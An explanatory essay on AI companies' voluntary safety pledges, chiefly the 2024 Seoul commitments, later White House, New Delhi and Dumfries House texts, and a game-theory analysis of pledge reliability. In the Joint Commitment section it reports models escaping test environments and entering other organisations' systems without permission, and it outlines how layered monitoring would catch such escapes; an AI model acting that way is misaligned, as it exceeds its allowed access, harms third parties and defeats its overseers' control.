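# AI companies as signatories of international safety commitments

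## What sixteen AI companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or the Seoul commitments for short. Each company promised to publish a document explaining how it would measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Each also agreed that, in an extreme case, it would not build or release a model.

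The Seoul promises came from firms based in six countries, many of them direct competitors, whereas international promises about dangerous technologies mostly come from states. The two governments that announced them took on no obligation by doing so. People who work on AI governance disagree about what such promises are worth. Some think a handful of companies can achieve much of what a treaty would, others think only states can ensure that such an agreement is kept, and others think the promises matter mainly as a first draft of law.

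The Seoul commitments are company pledges, which are public promises by companies about their own conduct, with no legal force of their own. They are not a treaty, which is a written agreement between states or international organisations that binds them under international law.

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models in existence, so the category changes as the technology advances. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that an earlier British definition referred to "today's most advanced models" and that the Seoul version dropped the word "today's". The paper's examples in mid-2024 were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, none of which would qualify now. A company whose best model trails the leaders can argue that it has no frontier model to assess, and the Seoul text doesn't specify how close to the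 leaders a model must be.

The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, in which each company explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides the contents into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. A framework usually works through a conditional rule, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as an "if-then commitment". If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company puts certain safeguards in place before it goes further.

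### From Bletchley to Seoul

Safety frameworks were less than a year old when the companies signed. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) dates the first company policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. The British government took up the idea while preparing its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) published their safety policies on 27 October 2023 at the technology secretary's request, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of good practices that included setting risk thresholds in advance and preparing to pause if a model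 reached one before the agreed safeguards were ready.

At the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November, twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed a declaration. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) assigns a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of frontier systems and encourages them to be open about their plans. On the second day a smaller group, without China, backed testing new models before and after release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies that took part, and all of them were later among the sixteen in Seoul. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of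 them had yet to provide access.

Britain co-chaired the follow-up meeting in Seoul six months later. This time the companies had their own text. It drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI regulation.

### Who signed

The UK Government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, listed sixteen organisations. Four more had joined by February 2025.

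| Region | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI (United States); Cohere (Canada) | Magic, NVIDIA (United States) |
| Europe | Mistral AI (France) | |
| Middle East | G42, Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) | |
| Asia | Naver, Samsung Electronics (South Korea); Zhipu.ai (China) | MiniMax, 01.AI (China) |

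On 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris, officials added the four later names to the web page that hosts the text, the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noted that the additions raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. The new signatories also included NVIDIA, which mainly designs the chips that other companies use to train their models.

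Governments signed separate papers. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration, in which they only "note" the companies' commitments. The next day, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed a longer statement, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces alongside the declaration. The ministers planned to identify their own risk thresholds with companies and researchers, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. In the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out together where risks become severe. China attended but signed neither paper, so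 Zhipu's promise had no counterpart from its own government.

### The preamble

The commitments run to fewer than a thousand words in the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). In the preamble, the companies undertake to follow a set of "voluntary commitments" and to show how they have done so in a safety framework published by the next summit, in France. That summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025), so the companies had a little under nine months. Three of the sixteen had a framework by the end of the month in which they signed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) puts the number that still had to write one at thirteen.

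In the preamble, the companies also say that they will in any case guard unreleased models against theft, encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and let people inside and outside the company try to make a model misbehave.

The preamble states that, because the science is still developing, the companies' approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve in the future", and that a company that changes its approach will say so publicly and give its reasons. Changes require no approval or advance notice, and nothing in the sentence rules out a weaker approach. This flexibility is understandable, since nobody in 2024 knew how to measure these risks well and a fixed method would have become outdated quickly. But it also lets a company drop a safeguard it finds inconvenient and stay within the text, provided it explains why.

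### Paragraphs I to V: managing risk

Eight numbered paragraphs follow. The first five concern the management of risk.

Under paragraph I, the companies will assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives. They promise to do so before release, but before and during training only "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. A company should look at what the model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work. It should also consider, as appropriate, the findings of independent evaluators and of the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

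In Paragraph II, the central part of the text, the companies promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company had adequately reduced it, and to check whether a model has breached those thresholds or is getting close. The passive wording leaves out who decides what is intolerable. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, says that the company does.

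A footnote lets companies define thresholds in several ways, and Koessler and colleagues explain the two main ones. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation authorities, for example, hold that failures which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold describes something the model can do, such as guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better founded in principle, but they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They also argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the harm would fall on the public, but in Seoul the companies kept that decision.

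As a result, thresholds differ from one company to the next. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automate an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on consequences. The model must give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 had no cyber threshold at all. Paragraph II allows all of this because it does not list the risks that need a threshold. The ministers' statement gives examples of severe risks, namely a model helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons and a model evading human oversight, but the companies are not parties to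 it.

The rest of paragraph II is softer, using "should" instead of "will". Companies should take input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. They should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. Their thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. So far, such agreements offer little guidance. The ministers in Seoul mentioned the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which are relevant to a threshold for weapons assistance but don't set one for AI models. If states ever agreed on AI thresholds by treaty, companies whose home governments had joined would already be expected to align with them. Two companies that signed the Seoul commitments could therefore face different expectations because of where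 their head offices are.

In Paragraph III, companies promise to explain how they will identify and put in place mitigations, the measures that reduce a risk. Its two examples are changing how a system behaves and strong security for the weights of unreleased models (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run).

The strongest promise is in paragraph IV. Companies will set out a process to follow when a model reaches a risk threshold, and that process must allow further development and release only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

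A company usually finds out what a model can do by building it, so in practice the promise "not to develop" a model has to mean stopping partway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, reads it in roughly this way. Its *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* treats restricting development and public release until effective safeguards exist as a key requirement of the commitments. This is probably the most workable reading, but a pause that ends once safeguards exist is milder than a promise not to develop the model "at all".

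Paragraph V is a promise to keep investing in better risk assessment, better thresholds and better mitigations, and to take account of emerging standards.

### Paragraphs VI to VIII: accountability and openness

In paragraph VI, the companies promise to adhere to the commitments in the first five paragraphs. They are to do this through internal governance arrangements that they review continuously, staff with assigned responsibilities, and enough resources. The paragraph does not require an outside audit.

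In Paragraph VII, the companies promise to be open with the public, with two exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree the company judges disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate.

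In Paragraph VIII, the companies promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them. A company that involves none of these groups can keep the promise by saying so.

The British menu of October 2023 was more demanding on several of these points. It recommended thresholds tied to observations so specific that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The closest the Seoul text comes is a footnote saying that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but it doesn't say who should be able to do so. The menu also recommended that companies inform the government when a model reached a threshold and again before release, and it suggested ways for outsiders to verify that a company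 was following its policy. The Seoul text requires none of these steps. However, the 2023 paper was only a set of suggestions that nobody had signed, and some detail may have been lost in getting sixteen companies to agree to the same words.

### A model that crosses its own threshold

Suppose a company's published framework has a biological threshold like OpenAI's, which METR quotes. A model crosses the threshold if it gives "novices", people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Three weeks before a planned release, the company's testers conclude that its new model has crossed the threshold. This scenario is realistic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced during 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had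 crossed a threshold.

The company has complied with paragraph I by testing the model before release, but it chose the tests and decided how much weight to give any outside evaluator. If its testers had judged the model's help to be real but not "meaningful", the company would have released the model on time. Because they found a breach, paragraph II requires the company to treat the risk as intolerable unless it can reduce it, though the company does not have to tell anyone yet.

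Paragraphs III and IV govern the next three weeks. The company follows the process in its framework. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter that blocks answers about pathogens, and tighten security around the weights. Then it assesses the risk again. If it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, it can release the model without anyone else's agreement. If it judges that the safeguards fall short, it must hold the model back and, in the extreme, stop work on it. The company decides how long it can look for a fix before the case counts as extreme. It also decides whether its own staff may use the model in the meantime, because the text doesn't define "deploy". The 2023 paper had treated internal use as small-scale deployment.

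The company can also revise the threshold so that the same model falls below it, for example by covering only help with *novel* biological threats, and publish its reasons. Outsiders might well call this cheating, with some justification, but the company could cite the sentence about approaches that "may evolve".

The remaining paragraphs require less of the company. Under V, it should work on better tests and safeguards. Under VI, it should already have made someone inside the company responsible for the decision. Under VII, it should report publicly on what it did, but it can reasonably keep much of the evidence private, because a detailed account of how a model helps with pathogens could increase risk. It should then offer that evidence to its home government, if it considers this appropriate. Under VIII, it should explain whether anyone outside the company took part.

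A company that cancelled a profitable model at this point would have honoured the commitments, but one that changed its threshold, withheld the test results for a stated reason and consulted no one could also make a decent case that it had.

### No inspector and no penalty

The text names no body to check whether companies comply and sets no penalty for those that do not. Home governments appear in it as advisers and recipients of information, not as inspectors. Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, quoted two early critics. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, had found no mention of consequences, and Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to companies deciding for themselves what is dangerous and what to do about it. Some who welcomed the commitments agreed that they were incomplete. In the government press release announcing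 them, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report prepared for the summit, called the commitments an important step but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That depends on how clearly the companies write their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which reviewed twelve frameworks, found the wording so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

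Unlike the other commitments, the deadline was easy to check. In February 2025, anyone could look online to see whether a signatory had published a safety framework. METR kept counting after that, and by December twelve of the twenty signatories had published one.

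## Other safety pledges that AI companies have signed

Leading AI companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, before Seoul. The main ones they have made since Seoul are two promises at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, an accord with President Trump in September 2026, and a set of principles from December 2026 that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Some companies have also signed texts specific to one jurisdiction, such as the commitments a Chinese industry association drew up in 2024 and the European Union's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with EU law.

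### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023, ten months before the Seoul summit, President Joe Biden brought seven companies to Washington to announce voluntary promises. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which later signed in Seoul. Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM, NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere, and Apple followed in 2024.

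The list has eight points. Each company promises to test a system before releasing it, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It will share what it learns about managing risks with other companies and with governments, guard the weights of unreleased models, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. It will also develop ways to mark AI-generated content and publish what its systems can and can't do. Finally, it will research harms such as bias and use AI on problems like cancer and climate change.

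The Seoul preamble covers the same eight points as the 2023 pledge, in the same order. The numbered paragraphs are new, and they add safety frameworks, thresholds and a promise to hold back a model. The 2023 promise on testing only required a company to run the tests, whatever the results.

The 2023 text is firmer than the Seoul commitments about which models it covers, though. Where it refers to particular models, it means those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other leading models on the market at the time. Unlike the Seoul definition of frontier AI, that baseline is fixed, so a company can't claim to be exempt because it has fallen behind its rivals.

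The promises took effect at once and had no end date. The White House appointed nobody to check on them, and the companies' record of keeping them was uneven. The Biden administration presented them as a first step toward rules, and said in the same announcement that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Biden signed the order that October, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress never passed a comparable law.

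### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. There, Indian and foreign companies made two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

One commitment is to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills. The other is to evaluate models in more languages and cultural settings, since developers have tended to test them mainly in English. Both are useful, particularly to countries that use AI models without building the leading ones, but neither covers thresholds, dangerous capabilities or holding a model back.

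Multilingual testing is relevant to severe risk in one way, though this is not the stated purpose of the commitments. A model that refuses to help with a weapon in English may be less likely to refuse in a language that was rare in its safety training, and a company that tests in more languages is more likely to find out.

The governments at the summit had moved in the same direction. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, contrasted their New Delhi Declaration with the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which focused heavily on safety. The New Delhi text stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, which MeriTalk found close to the Trump administration's position. In Seoul, ministers had at least planned to work out their own risk thresholds alongside the companies.

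### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed another pledge on severe risk in Washington. The two-page document is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The title is misleading because "superintelligence" ordinarily means a machine far more capable than any human. Trump uses the phrase for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). The Joint Commitment covers the frontier models that companies are training and selling now.

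*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each of the accord's four layers of control.

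1. **Internal controls.** A company should monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The risks to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its job is to check that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
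3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator.** The auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

Large banks arrange their controls similarly, with one group managing a risk, others checking that group's work, and the board overseeing them all. The clause about hacking is specific to AI, and recent events explain why it is there. Mascellino notes that by the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

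If something like this happens again at one of the six companies, the monitoring should catch the model as it leaves the test environment, and ideally stop it. If the monitoring fails, the internal team should notice and have it repaired. The auditor later assesses whether the repaired controls work, and the board committee reads the reports and makes sure that nobody has dropped the matter. The four layers don't require the company to tell the public, or the owner of the system the model entered, about the incident. They also don't settle whether the model can go on sale.

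The Joint Commitment provides for an outside audit, which the Seoul text lacks, but it has no thresholds like those in the Seoul text. An auditor could therefore report that every control on a model works as designed, even if the model should not exist under the company's own Seoul framework.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later.

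### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding", a phrase with no legal meaning. According to Mascellino, the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no way of enforcing it. A company that breaks the agreement risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. His displeasure may matter because the federal government is a large customer for AI and controls the export of advanced chips. But this pressure depends on who is president and what his priorities are at the time, so other companies and countries can't rely on it.

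Trump presented self-policing as the right approach, not a compromise. According to Duball, he argued that it is very hard for an outsider to come in and examine such complex models. Yet the text he had just signed requires each company to hire an outsider to do something close to that. He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber and colleagues reported, and of naming someone to oversee the agreement.

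The signatories were more guarded about what they had achieved. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Amodei, who had been calling for slower development, said that ways to address the risks were still under discussion. Critics thought even these assessments were too generous. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger. Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

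### Who stayed out

Five of the six companies had already signed in Seoul, and NVIDIA had joined by early 2025. The other fourteen Seoul signatories are not part of the agreement with the American president. Nine of them have their headquarters outside the United States, so their absence is not surprising. The other five, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Inflection AI and Magic, are American.

Amazon and Microsoft matter most because both were among the seven companies at the White House in 2023, develop their own models, and run data centres that other AI developers depend on. The Joint Commitment sets out what companies that train and deploy frontier models *should* do, so one could read it as a standard for Amazon and Microsoft too. But neither has promised to meet it, and the deadlines that followed apply only to the six.

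### Deadlines and a task force

The September text had no dates. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that its leaders would be the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition and consumer deception. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Gold (2026) described in *White House's AI task force gets to work* a 120-day window for its work, which would close in mid-February 2027 if counted from that day. The task force's first step was to commission the president's scientific advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

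On 3 December the task force met the six companies and they agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out from the White House's own statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

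By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

Reports disagree about whether these deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor describing the accord itself as nonbinding, and Stan says that the pledges remain voluntary. "Voluntary" is the more accurate description, because the companies' agreement to the dates does not create a legal duty to meet them.

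The dates will still make the agreement easier to judge, because in January anyone can ask six companies whether they have hired an auditor, and whom. It will be harder to find out what the auditor does. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Oddly, the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards for the controls it is supposed to assess. Perhaps the companies want auditors to help write those standards, which would bring in expertise but leave the auditors judging their own work.

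According to LaCasse, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds also pressed the task force in November, writing to its chair, Jay Clayton, to ask for strong security standards for autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the task force set its dates, a different group gathered at Buckingham Palace to launch ten principles for AI. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, in September. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the meeting was to consider whether they could "collectively" champion a set of principles, and the foundation then ran confidential discussions to develop the text. Ditchley is a British non-profit that organises private conferences, mostly on relations between Britain and the United States.

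The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that, under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, its benefits should be shared fairly, and humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. LaCasse adds that systems should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. At the launch, Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, warned against building AI as an autonomous entity to which people might cede control.

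It is unclear whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to "signatories" that include Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft. Thesis9, in *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), also writes that companies put their names to the text. But The Straits Times says the guidelines were "developed with" the companies, and Constantin, in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026), says they were "drawn up with" the companies. Helping to write a text is a weaker act than signing it, and Ditchley's account of how the principles came about is at least as consistent with the companies only having helped. Until there is a list of signatures, it is safer to call them contributors.

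The answer would change little in practice. The principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, as Thesis9 points out, and Ditchley does not intend them to prescribe a system of regulation. No government is a party to them either. The King convened the talks and a private foundation published the result, so it is hard to say that the "UK" secured anything, despite LaCasse's headline. Thesis9 suggests that people could later quote the principles back at the companies. That is possible, but it is much harder to hold a company to a principle such as fairness than to a promise to publish a document by February.

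### How the pledges compare

| Pledge | Companies | Promised to | Main content | Outside check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16, nearly all American | US government | Testing before release, security, marking of AI content | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20, from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia | UK and South Korean governments, and the public | Safety framework by February 2025, thresholds, no release in the extreme | None |
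| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Indian and foreign companies | Indian government as summit host | Data on AI use, evaluation in more languages | None |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6, all American | US president | Four layers of control, with first steps due by 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor that each company hires |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others (reports differ on whether they signed) | No government | Ten broad principles, including human control | None |

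The Seoul and New Delhi commitments are international because companies from several countries made the same promise at a summit of states. The two White House texts are agreements between the US government and, with a few exceptions in 2023, American companies. The Dumfries House pledge is harder to classify because the host was British and most of the companies are American, but no state was a party to it.

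An advantage of a domestic agreement is that the American government can summon the heads of these companies and could pass laws that bind them, whereas South Korea has much less power over a developer in San Francisco. But other countries have no say in a domestic agreement. If the task force decided in February that the audits were unnecessary, a British or Indian official whose country relies on the same models could cite no agreed text except Seoul's.

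The pledges have varied in how much they focus on severe risk. The 2023 list included biological and cyber risks among many other topics, the Seoul text focused on severe risk, and the New Delhi text left it out almost entirely. The Joint Commitment returned to it, with a new emphasis on models that break into systems without being told to. The Dumfries House text mentions loss of human control, but only as a principle. Only the Seoul text includes a promise not to build or release a model whose risks the company can't contain.

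The six companies could combine the two approaches without signing anything new. Each has to hire an auditor by the end of December, and each agreed in Seoul to follow a safety framework with thresholds. If a company had its auditor check its conduct against that framework, its Seoul commitments would gain the outside check they have lacked. The Joint Commitment allows this but doesn't require it, so a company could have its auditor examine only the controls and still comply.

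## The view that a few companies can do the work of a treaty

A treaty on frontier AI would mostly limit what a small number of developers do, such as which models they train and release and how well they guard the weights. Those developers could in principle agree to the same limits themselves, without waiting for states to negotiate. The case for relying on them has five premises:

- Only a handful of companies can train frontier models.
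- Those companies control the conduct that an agreement would have to limit.
- They can agree within weeks or months on what would take states years.
- A company's promise covers its work in every country.
- Reputation, audits or contracts can make the promise credible.

### Who holds it

Few people defend the whole argument, but many hold parts of it. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, written for the Carnegie Endowment shortly before the Paris summit, Singer (2025) suggested that a consensus among companies could offer "an informal pathway" to international rules. The US and Chinese governments had agreed on little about AI beyond keeping decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, but seventeen Chinese companies had just made safety promises that resembled the Seoul commitments. Singer hoped that companies could make progress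 where their governments had not, but he called their pledges "temporary scaffolding" and "not a replacement for regulation".

In the UK government's 2024 announcement of the Seoul commitments, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that they set "a precedent for global standards on AI safety", which is a smaller achievement than replacing a treaty.

Defenders of self-regulation welcomed the Joint Commitment of September 2026. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, saw in it "a path toward a self-regulation standard", though he thought it left questions unanswered. Trump called it "almost like a constitution, in a way", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The agreement covers six American companies, so supporting it doesn't commit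 them to the view that a few companies can do the work of an international treaty.

Bremmer and Suleyman accepted most of the premises but rejected the conclusion in *The AI power paradox* (2023). Bremmer is a political scientist, and Suleyman then led Inflection AI, which had just signed the White House commitments. They expected "a handful of private businesses" to determine the course of AI for at least the next few years, and wanted companies to be "signatories to any agreements on AI". But they considered voluntary pledges "no substitute" for binding national and international rules.

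### Few developers, with control over the risky decisions

The comparison with nuclear weapons shows why the first two premises are attractive. A government that signs a nuclear arms treaty is limiting weapons it owns, but the leading AI models belong to private companies. Bremmer and Suleyman observed that, outside China, these companies also decide what the models can do and who may use them. A government that signed an AI treaty would have to pass its obligations on to the companies, a step that a company pledge avoids.

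Concentration may not last, however. Bremmer and Suleyman noted that within three years of the release of GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth its size. They expected later models to follow the same path. If a dangerous capability spreads this way, restraint by the leading companies only delays it. It is also unclear whether the signatories are the companies at the frontier. But the spread of models is a problem for treaties too, because governments can do little to stop people copying a model once it is public. This objection therefore gives little reason to prefer a treaty to company pledges.

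The premise about control is weakest in China, where, as Bremmer and Suleyman put it, the state has integrated technology companies into its own fabric. Singer was impressed by Chinese safety commitments that came from an industry alliance guided by a government ministry. He thought this backing gave the promises extra weight. That is plausible, but it also means that a Chinese company may not be free to keep a promise its government comes to dislike. American companies are more independent, but a government that sees AI as a race against a rival has reason to press its companies to keep developing it.

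### Speed and reach

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the White House commitments in 2023 because companies and officials can write and revise such promises "much faster than hard law proposals" (ITIF, *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance on Managing AI Risks*, 2023). The Dumfries House Principles took about two months to negotiate, according to LaCasse. States are slower even when writing non-binding texts. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) cites UNESCO, whose members voted in November 2019 to begin a two-year process for writing a recommendation on AI ethics.

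Companies can agree quickly partly because their agreements ask little of them, as with the broad principles from Dumfries House. A treaty with inspections and penalties would take longer but contain more. Speed is most valuable after signing, when new tests or dangers make the old wording obsolete. Under the Seoul commitments, a company can strengthen or weaken its framework without reopening negotiations with fifteen other companies.

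A promise about a company's own conduct also applies in more places than a national law. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies can generally relocate easily. Strict rules in one country could therefore lead governments to compete for companies by relaxing their rules. If a company moved from California to Abu Dhabi, its Seoul promise would still apply even though American law would not.

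Companies make different promises in different places. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* mentions White House commitments, the European Union's Code of Practice and work with Britain's AI Security Institute. Even a broad promise covers only the company that made it. A developer that has signed nothing can carry on as before, but a treaty could require its home government to stop it.

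### Why small numbers help

Suppose several companies promise not to build a dangerous kind of model. Each would prefer that nobody built it, but a company that keeps its word while a rival doesn't will lose business and face the danger anyway. The table gives one company's payoffs, in arbitrary units where higher is better.

| | All the others keep the promise | At least one other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
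| This company keeps it | 4 | 1 |
| This company breaks it | 3 | 2 |

The company's best choice depends on the probability, *p*, it assigns to all the others keeping the promise. Keeping the promise is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*. Breaking it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, and keeping the promise is better when *p* is higher. Askell and colleagues use the same comparison, in general form, for two companies.

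A probability of one half sounds easy to reach, but it is the probability that *every* other company keeps its word. If each does so independently with probability *q*, then with four others *p* is *q*⁴, and with fifteen others it is *q*¹⁵. The reliability that each company needs rises quickly with the size of the group:

| Companies in the agreement | Reliability needed from each of the others |
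|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | about 84% |
| 6, as in the Joint Commitment | about 87% |
| 16, as in Seoul in May 2024 | about 95.5% |
| 20, as in Seoul by February 2025 | about 96.4% |

If each company were 90% likely to keep the promise, the chance that four others all kept it would be about 66%, and it would make sense for a company to keep it too. With fifteen others, the chance would be about 21%, and even a company that wanted the agreement to succeed would do better to break it.

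The calculation probably makes large agreements look worse than they are. Companies watch one another and face similar pressures, so their decisions are not independent. A breach by a small company would also do less damage than one by OpenAI or Google. If only five of the sixteen Seoul companies could build the model in question, the table's row for five companies is the relevant one.

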